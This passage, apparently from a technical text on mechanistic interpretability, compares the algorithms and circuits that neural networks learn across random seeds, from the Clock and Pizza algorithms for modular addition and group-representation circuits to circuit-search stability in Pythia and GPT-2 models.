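Modular addition is a good task for testing these predictions because small networks learn it perfectly and researchers have examined many of these networks in detail. The network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must output their sum modulo p. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks use one algorithm or several.

### The Clock and the Pizza

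The two best-known algorithms place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, this is a clock face with 30° between hours.

Nanda and colleagues described the Clock algorithm in 2023, after finding it in a small transformer:

1. Represent a by the point (cos wa, sin wa), and b in the same way.
2. Add the two angles. The new point has coordinates cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb, so the network has to multiply numbers that come from a by numbers that come from b.
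3. Give each possible answer c the logit cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that seem to avoid the multiplication. They called the alternative the Pizza algorithm:

1. Place a and b on the circle as before.
2. Take the midpoint (x, y) of the two points. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and its angle is half of w(a + b), or directly opposite that.
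3. Double the angle by using absolute values. The numbers |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 are close to the coordinates of a point at angle w(a + b), at the same distance from the centre.
4. Compare this point with each possible answer. The logit is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

Pairs of ReLU units can compute these absolute values, as they do in XOR network B.

On the clock face, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both give 1. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies opposite, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30° (mod 360°), which is one o'clock. The table shows the logits from the two formulas.

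| Sum | Correct answer | Clock: correct answer | Clock: best wrong answer | Pizza: correct answer | Pizza: best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 9 + 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm fails on 9 + 3 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak logits. Networks compensate by using several frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another.

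Zhong and colleagues also found extra circles that seem only to cover these weak spots. On these circles, each number sits at twice its usual angle. On our clock face, 9 and 3 would land on the same point, and the network could read the answer from the opposite side of the circle. Removing the extra circles from the trained Pizza network lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles form early to help the main circles, and that weight decay later makes them nearly irrelevant.

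### Telling the two apart in trained networks

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with p = 59 on 80% of the 3,481 possible sums. They kept only the networks that got every remaining sum right, so the networks had equal accuracy on those sums but not necessarily equal loss. Some networks had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which could add the two embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent a and b) but not multiply them.

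They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It is 100% if the two responses always point in the same direction.
- **Distance irrelevance** is the spread of the correct answer's logit among sums with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all sums. A low value means that the logit depends mostly on how far apart the inputs are.

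We can calculate the score of a perfect Clock or Pizza from its formula. For a single-frequency Clock, the similarity between the two responses is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs.

| Measure | Perfect Pizza | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention | Perfect Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% | 0% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | About 1, with a little random noise |

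The network with constant attention is close to a perfect Pizza. The other network is closer to a Clock, but its gradient symmetricity is well above zero.

Zhong and colleagues then reduced the embeddings to a single circle. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, but its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. The ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. After this reduction, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Because the two formulas have a correlation of about 0.9, the 75% is not evidence that the network also uses the Clock algorithm.

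Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than attention, since each attention weight remains a single number. After several attempts, they also obtained a Pizza in a network of width 1,024 with fully ordinary attention, so the type of attention doesn't completely determine which algorithm a network learns.

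These comparisons leave out most of the networks. Zhong and colleagues classed the embeddings of only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers as circular, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. The test for circles was strict, though, and may have missed some, because it checked for a single frequency in each principal component (a direction of greatest variation). If two circles have similar sizes, their frequencies can mix in one component.

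### The case for a single algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the known solutions are versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the number that the two cosets share.

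A unit tuned to a single frequency can do something similar. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, its response repeats every six numbers, so it depends only on the remainder after dividing by 6. With modulus 67 and the same frequency, the response no longer repeats exactly, but the unit still responds to numbers close together on that frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. The network combines units of several frequencies, and the correct answer is the one they all support.

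They tested this on transformers and ordinary feed-forward networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, the total input to nearly every unit was close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where the phases φ and ψ set the values of a and b to which the unit responds most. In many of the training set-ups they tried, they could replace all units with fitted waves of this kind, or with combinations of waves in later layers, and still keep 100% accuracy.

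This is good evidence for a shared general method. But McCracken and colleagues say that two very different circuits, Pizza and Clock, could compute the features this method uses, so networks that share the method could still use different algorithms at a finer level of detail.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the circuits themselves are the same. They took one Clock and one Pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues. In each, they selected a group of hidden units that shared a frequency and examined the units' total inputs over all sums. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in these inputs, and the points formed a disc.

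If φ = ψ in every unit, trigonometry explains the disc:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The group's total inputs then depend on two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle. This sum is twice the midpoint used in the Pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the inputs depend on all four of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. Together, these four coordinates give points on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in networks that concatenate the embeddings (place them side by side) instead of adding them.

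The torus preserves the order of the inputs, while the disc discards it, much as XOR network A discards the difference between (0,1) and (1,0). A linear map can therefore turn the torus into the disc, but no map can recover the torus from the disc.

### How different are the Clock and the Pizza?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which inputs each hidden unit responded to most. They compared the distributions across types using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and did the same for the two measures from Zhong and colleagues.

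| Comparison | Inputs that units respond to most | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Constant attention and concatenated inputs | 0.20 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Ordinary attention and concatenated inputs | 0.17 | 1.26 | 1.11 |

In the first column of results, the two types of attention are almost the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that the older measures also show only a small distance between them, but a distance of 0.77 is not small. Neither older measure classifies every network correctly, but both detect a difference between the groups. The exact values call for some caution because the method sets its scale separately for each comparison, so two tight clusters can get a large value even if they lie close together.

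The disc and the low gradient symmetricity may both be real. The disc describes the hidden units' inputs on the 3,481 actual sums, while gradient symmetricity measures what happens when we change an embedding slightly. In a network with ordinary attention, such a change also affects how much attention each input gets.

Distance irrelevance is harder to reconcile with a pure Pizza, because the measure uses only actual sums. On the disc, hidden units respond weakly when a and b are far apart, so the correct answer's logit should be lower too. In the Clock network from Zhong and colleagues, that logit is hardly lower, and accuracy with a single circle doesn't depend on a − b either, so something else in the network must make up for the weak response.

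The correct logit in ordinary-attention networks has two likely explanations for not depending on a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some hidden units in these networks also contain a wave that depends on a + b, which is what the Clock's multiplication produces. The output of attention also bypasses the hidden units and reaches the final layer through the residual stream. We could test both explanations by removing the extra wave or blocking the residual route, and checking whether the correct logit begins to depend on a − b. If it does, these networks probably combine part of a Clock with a Pizza.

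The answer to whether the two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on the level of description.

| Description | Constant and ordinary attention | Added and concatenated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Combine waves of several frequencies to find the sum | Same | Same |
| Geometry of the first hidden layer | Usually the same disc | Disc and torus |
| Effect of a − b on the correct answer's logit | Different on average | Different |

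The large experiment also used much weaker weight decay than the original, and its training settings differed between types of attention. The direct comparison of the released networks avoids these problems, but it covers only one network of each kind.

Zhong and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, and later papers use both accounts. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the Pizza as proof that several algorithms can solve the same task, but also describes the approximate-coset theory as unifying the known addition algorithms. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes a transformer trained on modular addition as implementing the Clock.

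### Why adding and concatenating give different circuits

Zhong and colleagues had already found in 2023, to their surprise, that networks that concatenated the inputs instead of adding their embeddings were less likely to have circular embeddings and had very high distance irrelevance. Giving a and b separate embedding tables, but still adding the embeddings, made little difference.

Adding embeddings from separate tables and concatenating embeddings from a shared table allow exactly the same functions here. In both cases, the first layer can learn any response to a and, independently, any response to b. The different results must therefore come from which solutions training tends to find, possibly because of weight decay.

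When the network adds embeddings from separate tables, one weight matrix processes both inputs. The inputs can share two directions in that matrix if their phases match, but they need four if the phases are unrelated. We calculate that matching the phases lowers the minimum squared norm of the embeddings and first-layer weights by about 29% when the phases are spread evenly around the circle. When the network concatenates embeddings from a shared table, each input has its own matrix. Each matrix can combine the same cosine and sine to produce any phase, so matching the phases does not lower the minimum norm.

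Weight decay should therefore favour the disc when the network adds and favour neither the disc nor the torus when it concatenates, which agrees with what Zhong and Moisescu-Pareja found. This calculation ignores differences in how well the disc and the torus separate the answers. We could test the explanation by training both types of network without weight decay. If the adding networks with separate tables still matched their phases just as closely, something other than weight decay would have to explain the preference for the disc.

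### How many frequencies a network learns

The number of frequencies also differs between networks. One reason to use several is to widen the gap between the logit of the correct answer and the highest logit of a wrong one. With p = 59 and one frequency, a Clock gives the correct answer a logit of 1 and the nearest wrong answer cos(2π/59), which is only 0.006 lower. Adding up Clock logits for the three frequencies in Zhong's main Pizza network (3, 17 and 44) raises the gap to 1.06. With all 29 distinct frequencies, the correct answer gets 29 and every wrong answer gets −½, so the gap is 29.5.

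McCracken and colleagues prove that a small number of randomly chosen frequencies is usually enough for a reasonable gap, and that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 59, four frequencies give a gap above 0.4 at least half the time. Multiplying the modulus by ten requires about two more frequencies. Their trained transformers and feed-forward networks follow the same logarithmic pattern.

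Training's bias towards large margins would seem to favour using every frequency. Gromov constructed a solution that does this for a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, and McCracken and colleagues report that Morwani and colleagues later proved it has the largest possible margin. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings do learn roughly p/2 frequencies. But adding either trainable embeddings or another hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies learned to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

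Our earlier formula for competing circuits, in which logits grow as the power κ of the weights, suggests an answer. With one hidden layer, κ is 2. Trainable embeddings or another layer increase it to 3. Suppose m frequencies use separate weights and contribute equally to a total logit of S. The squared norm of the weights is then proportional to S^(2/κ) m^(1 − 2/κ). The table gives this value for p = 59, with S chosen so that the gap is always 1.

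| Frequencies | Relative squared norm, κ = 2 | Relative squared norm, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 31 |
| 3 (3, 17 and 44) | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| All 29 | 0.98 | 3.0 |

When κ = 2, spreading the logit over more frequencies adds no penalty, so the network benefits from using them all. Each extra frequency does add a penalty when κ = 3. The total is slightly lower for three frequencies than for 29, and may be lower still for some number in between. This is only a rough explanation, because real circuits share some weights and the formula ignores biases, but it predicts the direction of both changes that McCracken and colleagues observed.

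### Why the frequencies vary between seeds

For a prime modulus, no frequency is better than any other. If we multiply every number by the same nonzero m and take remainders, correct sums remain correct, and a circuit of frequency k becomes one of frequency km. With the right m, this symmetry turns any frequency into any other. As long as the training sums are a random sample, our theory predicts an exact tie between frequencies, and the seed determines which ones a network learns. If each network with p = 59 learned three of the 29 frequencies, chosen at random, about 71% of pairs of networks would have none in common.

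With a composite modulus, some frequencies are no longer equivalent. When the modulus is 66, for example, no relabelling that preserves addition can turn frequency 11, which repeats every six numbers, into frequency 1. Networks could therefore learn some frequencies more often than others, and McCracken and colleagues found that, in every architecture they tested, networks more often learned frequencies that give exact cosets.

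*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how the random seed determines which frequency each unit learns in a two-layer network. Each unit's initial weights contain a little of every frequency, and one comes to dominate during training. Which one depends on how large each frequency is at the start and how well its phases match those needed for the correct answer. This implies that we could predict a unit's final frequency from its initial weights. The mechanism resembles our earlier example, in which a solution with a head start beat one that grew faster.

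The theory starts by decomposing the weights into frequencies, so it assumes that frequencies are the right description. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes this assumption and tries to explain why training would produce frequencies at all. Its explanation is based on the statistics of the training data, which determine the largest terms in the gradient.

*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (Hwang and Park, 2026) gives a different answer based on the rules of addition. A network that has learned that a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) has to treat the numbers as a cycle. Hwang and Park argue that this constraint, together with a preference for few dimensions, produces circular embeddings. In 20 runs per task, networks reached perfect test accuracy once their violations of such rules fell below a certain level. However, a network that gets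 every sum right can hardly violate the rules of addition, so the correlation doesn't show that learning the rules came first. Hwang and Park also found that encouraging the symmetries made networks generalise sooner, which is better evidence.

### Group composition

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five items form a group called S5, where the rule is to carry out one rearrangement after another. The order of the two inputs matters in S5, unlike in modular addition.

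Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group and includes the Clock as a special case. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c a logit equal to the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of the entries on its diagonal. This is largest when c = ab.

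For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by wa and wb, and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's logit. Each frequency w gives a different representation.

Chughtai and colleagues found two representations in their main S5 network. The "sign" representation assigns each rearrangement 1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does. The "standard" representation assigns each rearrangement a 4 × 4 matrix. Of the 128 hidden units, 7 handled sign, 119 handled standard and 2 were always off. Removing the part of the hidden layer that carried ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

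Across 50 seeds, most networks learned two representations, usually these two, but some learned more or different ones. The table uses standard textbook values to show what each representation can contribute. The gap is the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong answer's logit, before the network scales the representation.

| Representation | Matrix size | Correct logit | Best wrong logit | Gap | How often networks learned it |
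|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Very often |
| Standard | 4 × 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Very often |
| Standard times sign | 4 × 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Less often |
| Two five-dimensional ones | 5 × 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Less often, about as often as standard times sign |
| Six-dimensional | 6 × 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 | Never |

Representations with smaller matrices are more common overall, but size does not fully predict how common a representation is. The five-dimensional representations appeared about as often as standard times sign, although they are larger. Standard appeared more often than standard times sign, which is the same size and, as Chughtai and colleagues point out, performs better for the same weight norm.

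We conjecture that the order of learning may partly explain this preference. Networks consistently learned sign early. Adding half a unit of sign to standard raises its gap from 2 to 3, which is the gap standard times sign already has. Adding sign to standard times sign gives no improvement, so standard is no longer at a disadvantage once a network has learned sign. The explanation is only partial because it predicts something closer to a tie than to a preference for standard.

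### Matrices or cosets

Stander and colleagues later reverse-engineered networks trained on the same permutation groups and concluded, as McCracken and colleagues describe it, that these networks use circuits based on cosets instead of the matrix algorithm.

For example, a coset circuit could use the rearrangements in S5 that send item 1 to position 3, which form a coset. The product ab belongs to this coset if, for some position j, b sends item 1 to j and a sends the item in j to position 3. A unit like the second one in XOR network A can detect when both conditions hold for a given j. If the network does this for every item and position, it can score each answer c by counting the items that ab and c send to the same place.

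That count equals the standard representation's logit plus 1, so the two algorithms' logits differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the network's probabilities. Finding ρ(ab) in the hidden layer doesn't distinguish the algorithms either, because a linear map can convert a table of where ab sends each item into the standard matrix. Much of the evidence for the matrix algorithm therefore fits the coset algorithm equally well. To tell them apart, we need to know what individual units compute before the network combines their outputs.

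McCracken and colleagues hope to unite the results on addition and permutations. They conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. Approximate cosets are needed because a group with a prime number of elements has no useful exact ones, since its only subgroups are the whole group and the single element that changes nothing. McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition. The evidence for permutation groups comes from Stander and colleagues, and many other groups remain untested.

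*The Discrete-Log Clock* describes an earlier study that found no clear pattern of frequencies in transformers trained on modular multiplication. For a prime modulus, every nonzero number is a power of one suitable number, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* analyses a trained transformer using waves in these exponents instead of in the numbers themselves. A researcher who looked only for waves in the numbers themselves could miss a Clock-like circuit and wrongly conclude that the algorithm had not replicated.

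### How the predictions fare

Most of these experiments came before our predictions, so they can't count as independent confirmation. They can still show where the theories fit the results and where they don't.

| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A step that every solution needs appears in every seed | First-layer units respond in waves across architectures | Consistent, but nobody has proved that the task requires waves |
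| Solutions with equal costs vary by seed | Networks learn different frequencies | Supported, though an even split needs a count over many seeds |
| Nearly tied solutions shift with small changes | Attention strength and width move networks between Clock and Pizza | Supported for logits, doubtful for the first hidden layer |
| A much cheaper solution dominates | Adding networks nearly always match their phases | Supported if weight decay is the cause |
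| The same ranking holds for every measure of cost | S5 networks prefer neither the smallest matrices nor the most efficient ones consistently | Contradicted, as we expected |
| Costs change with the architecture | Concatenating gives a torus, and trainable embeddings reduce the number of frequencies | Supported |

If one network trained on addition modulo 59 has a frequency-17 circuit, we should expect the next network to use waves too, but not necessarily at that frequency. Its representations should form a disc if it adds its input embeddings and a torus if it concatenates them. In networks trained on the group S5, the sign and standard representations are likely to appear with a new seed, but we can't rely on seeing both.

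The group S6, the set of rearrangements of six items, would allow a sharper test. It has an unusual relabelling of its elements that preserves the group operation but swaps the standard representation with a different one of the same size. If training doesn't depend on how the elements are labelled, networks should learn the two representations equally often. Chughtai and colleagues trained only four seeds of each architecture on S6, which is too few to check this, but a few hundred would be enough.

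## Tests in recurrent networks and language models

Researchers can describe a small addition network almost completely. For a language model, they usually have only a list of attention heads and connections found by a search procedure, so they compare networks trained from different seeds by comparing these lists. The lists can differ even when the networks work the same way, because the search may give a different list each time it runs or because a single network may contain several sets of parts that each account for its behaviour.

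### One network can contain several circuits

Suppose a network has four hidden units, two from XOR network A and two from B, with their original weights. Its output is the sum of A's and B's outputs, which is 2 on (0,1) and (1,0) and 0 on the other two inputs. We count any output above ½ as a 1. If we delete A's units, the network still gets every input right by comparing the inputs, and if we delete B's instead, it does so by counting and cancelling. Two researchers could therefore report different circuits for this network, each of which reproduces all its answers. Someone who found A's circuit in this network and B's in a network trained from another seed might conclude that the two networks had learned different algorithms, even if both contained both circuits.

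A single circuit can also have several interpretations. In network B, one hidden unit is on when only a is 1, and the other is on when only b is 1. The output could be either the OR or the XOR of the two units, because the gates differ only when both units are on, and no input turns both on. To distinguish them by intervention, we can run B on (0,1) and overwrite its first unit with the value from (1,0). Both units are then on and the output is 2, which counts as a 1, so OR is the better description.

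Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They deleted its units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 subnetworks that still gave all the right answers. On average, they found 536 consistent ways to interpret a subnetwork's units as logic gates.

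They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that might implement them. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, with 159 successful placements in all. Interventions can therefore rule out some explanations and still leave more than one.

These counts overstate the number of different algorithms. In our four-unit network, six of the 16 possible subsets of units classify every input correctly, but only two of the six need all their units. Méloux and colleagues did not require their 85 circuits to be minimal, so many of them may be smaller circuits with extra parts that don't affect the output.

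As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the deletion method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because a network with more tasks may use a smaller part of itself for each one. A large language model has many more components than any one narrow behaviour needs, so we might expect it to contain several valid circuits for that behaviour too.

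### Running the same search twice

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured how much circuits vary within one language model. In its word-copying task, the model read five random words, a target word and ten more random words, then the first five again, and had to predict the target. To find each circuit, a standard search called ACDC went through the model's connections one at a time and removed those that hardly affected its output. The researchers ran the search on five Pythia models, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. They repeated each search three times with fresh examples, producing 75 circuits in total.

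The overlap below is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model (parameters) | Overlap, words of similar frequency | Overlap, words of different frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In the largest model, two searches using the same kind of words found circuits that overlapped by only 0.39. If the two circuits are the same size, each shares about 56% of its connections with the other. Finding the same overlap between two seeds would therefore be no reason to think that the seeds differed.

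Changing the frequency of the words lowered the overlap slightly. To test whether the models handle rare and common words differently, the researchers added the connections that appeared in only one condition to those that appeared in every condition. The additions raised accuracy on other frequencies by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, so they were not specialised for particular words. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules, so the method can find specialisation when it exists.

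A possible remedy for unstable searches is to keep only the parts that nearly every search finds. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. In its main image experiments, each example is left out of a subset with probability 0.6, and the final circuit keeps a part only if more than 95% of the searches select it.

This makes the circuit more stable when one example is replaced. Each example appears in only 40% of the subsets, so replacing one can affect at most 40% of the searches. If more than 95% of the searches selected a part before the change, more than 55% still will. Replacing two examples could affect 64% of the searches, which is too many to guarantee that a majority will still select the part.

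On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer connections than the ordinary circuits and matched their perfect accuracy. Many of the connections an ordinary search returns are evidently unnecessary.

However, a strict rule can remove parts that the network needs. Suppose a search of our four-unit network returns A's units half the time and B's the other half. No unit reaches 95%, so the certified circuit is empty, although the network can't work without one of the two pairs. Similarly, in the Pythia models, the connections that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those that appeared in most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model but the smallest. Anani and colleagues' guarantee also covers only changes to the examples, so a network trained with another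 seed may not contain the certified circuit.

### How to compare two seeds

These results suggest doing the comparison in this order:

1. Run the search several times in each network with fresh examples, and record how much the results overlap.
2. Align the networks, as described in the first check.
3. Intervene on the matched parts and see whether the effects are the same. Then switch off the circuit and check whether other parts can do its job.
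4. Compare the difference between seeds with the difference between repeated searches of one network.

For example, if repeated searches of one network overlap by 0.45 and searches of two aligned networks trained from different seeds overlap by 0.43, there is almost no evidence that the circuits differ. An overlap of 0.10 between the two networks would be some evidence of a difference, but interventions would still have to confirm it.

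The third step needs more examples than researchers often use, because when they test many candidates, one is likely to pass by chance. He and colleagues simulated cases where the best set of attention heads fell half a percentage point short of a chosen success rate. When a researcher tested every candidate set on the same 100 prompts, at least one appeared to reach the threshold 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, this still happened 16% of the time.

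### Recurrent networks that track parity

One way to avoid an unstable search is to test every possible set of parts. He and colleagues did this with 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in their hidden units. Each had six hidden units and had learned to classify the number of 1s so far as odd or even. The networks differed only in their training runs, and all were 100% accurate.

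To test a set of units, He and colleagues let a network read three digits, then replaced those units' values with the ones they took after a different set of three digits. The network then read three more digits. The intervention succeeded if the final answer matched the combined parity of these last three digits and the three that produced the substituted values. They then found each network's circuit size, as defined earlier, using a success threshold of 90%.

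| Units needed | Number of networks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 1 |

If we choose two of the 30 networks at random, they have the same circuit size only about half the time.

To be accurate, though, all 30 networks must carry the parity forward from digit to digit. If two sequences with different parity left a network in the same state, it would give the same answer to both after the same further digits, and one answer would be wrong. The experiment measures how many units each network needs for this step. The result matches the prediction in our table that when parts are redundant, their number varies but the step persists.

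The 90% threshold is less strict than it seems. In half of the 512 combinations of digits, the original and substituted digits have the same parity, so the intervention can succeed even if the chosen units carry no information about parity. If all of these cases succeed, a score of 90% requires only 80% success in the rest. A threshold can also exaggerate small differences. In one network, the circuit size fell from four units to three between two points in training because the best set of three's score rose above 90%, although accuracy was 100% at both points.

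We also can't tell from these sizes whether the networks use different algorithms at a finer level. One network might store the parity in two units and another might spread it over four, but both might update it in the same way. To find out, we'd need to trace how each network changes its stored value when it reads a 1.

### Choosing the right name in GPT-2

He and colleagues ran a similar test on six language models with the same architecture as GPT-2 small. One was OpenAI's original, and the other five came from a Stanford project that used the same training recipe with five different seeds. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. All six did this correctly at least 98.9% of the time.

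He and colleagues tested all 16,384 subsets of each model's 14 most influential heads. They replaced the heads' outputs at the last word with those from a sentence that repeated the other name, and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. They also tested every pair of the model's 144 heads. In the table, 8.4 means head 4 in layer 8.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
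|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 8.10, 8.6, 7.9 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 10.10, 8.4 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 10.7, 8.0 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 10.5, 8.7 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 10.0, 8.6 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 9.0, 8.7 |

The original model needs three heads, while the others need two. The difference is clear because the original's best pair succeeds less than half the time. But OpenAI's training differed from Stanford's in more than the seed, so the seed may not be the cause.

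The five Stanford models are a cleaner comparison, and they are quite consistent. In each, exactly one pair of heads is sufficient at the 90% threshold. If we treat one model as the anchor, the other four match it in circuit size, which gives 95% confidence that the probability of a match is above 47%. At a 95% threshold, two of the five models need a third head, but their best pairs are only a few percentage points behind those of the other three. During the second half of its training, one of the Stanford models went from two heads to three and back at this threshold, so the difference between seeds is no larger than the changes within a single run.

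Every Stanford model combines a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10. Parameter symmetries can reorder heads within a layer but can't exchange them between layers, so the models could have used different layers. The head numbers look random. Only one of the ten pairs of models has the same head number in layer 8, close to the 0.8 matches expected by chance.

We noticed the pattern of layers only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation in new seeds. The pattern also doesn't show that the two heads divide the work the same way in every model. He and colleagues measured the joint effect of each pair, but one could test this by following the information through each head separately.

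*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes an earlier study with similar results. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for this task and one other through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the algorithm stayed the same while the individual components changed. They varied training time and model size instead of the seed, and did not test whether the changes in components affected what the circuit computed. Still, we would expect these results if redundant heads can take over from one another without raising the loss.

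### Which attention heads recur

Studying one task can show only whether a few heads replicate. Bali and colleagues compared all the attention heads in 26 model configurations. Twenty-four had two, four or eight layers and were trained from 50 seeds each. The other two had GPT-2 small's architecture and were trained from five seeds each.

Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns, which record how much each word attends to itself and to every earlier word. A head's query and key matrices can change together without changing its pattern, so comparing patterns requires no rotation of the heads. For each head in one network, they found the most similar head in the same layer of another, and averaged the similarity over 100 prompts and all the other seeds. They call this average the head's stability. It is 1 if every other network has a head with the same pattern.

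In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Other deep models showed a similar dip in their middle layers, and the dip was larger in deeper models. The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, which suggests that different sets of heads can produce similar overall information.

A high stability score is weaker evidence of replication than it may seem, because short prompts make quite different patterns look similar. Suppose one head always attends to the first word and another spreads its attention evenly over all the words so far. On a prompt of n words, the similarity between them is

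√[(1 + ½ + … + 1/n) / n]

This is 0.68 for five words and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, but the measure itself could cause some of this fall.

The dip in the middle layers has a similar problem. Heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours more than middle-layer heads do, so it's easier to find a good match for them in another network. A middle-layer head with an unusual pattern will have a poor match unless the other network contains the same pattern. It would help to subtract the similarity between heads that have no reason to match, such as different heads in the same network.

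### How weight decay affects the heads

Bali and colleagues also trained each architecture with two optimisers, Adam and AdamW. AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. It made heads clearly more stable in the eight- and twelve-layer models and in all attention-only models. The gain was small in two- and four-layer models of the usual design. In most cases, the choice of optimiser hardly changed how well the models predicted text.

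Two teams could therefore train models to almost equal loss and find that their heads replicate across seeds to different degrees because they used different optimisers. Our theory predicts that weight decay will make seeds more alike if it favours one solution over the others. As we said earlier, weight decay should also reduce the freedom in the query and key matrices to a rotation, but this can't explain the result because that freedom doesn't affect attention patterns.

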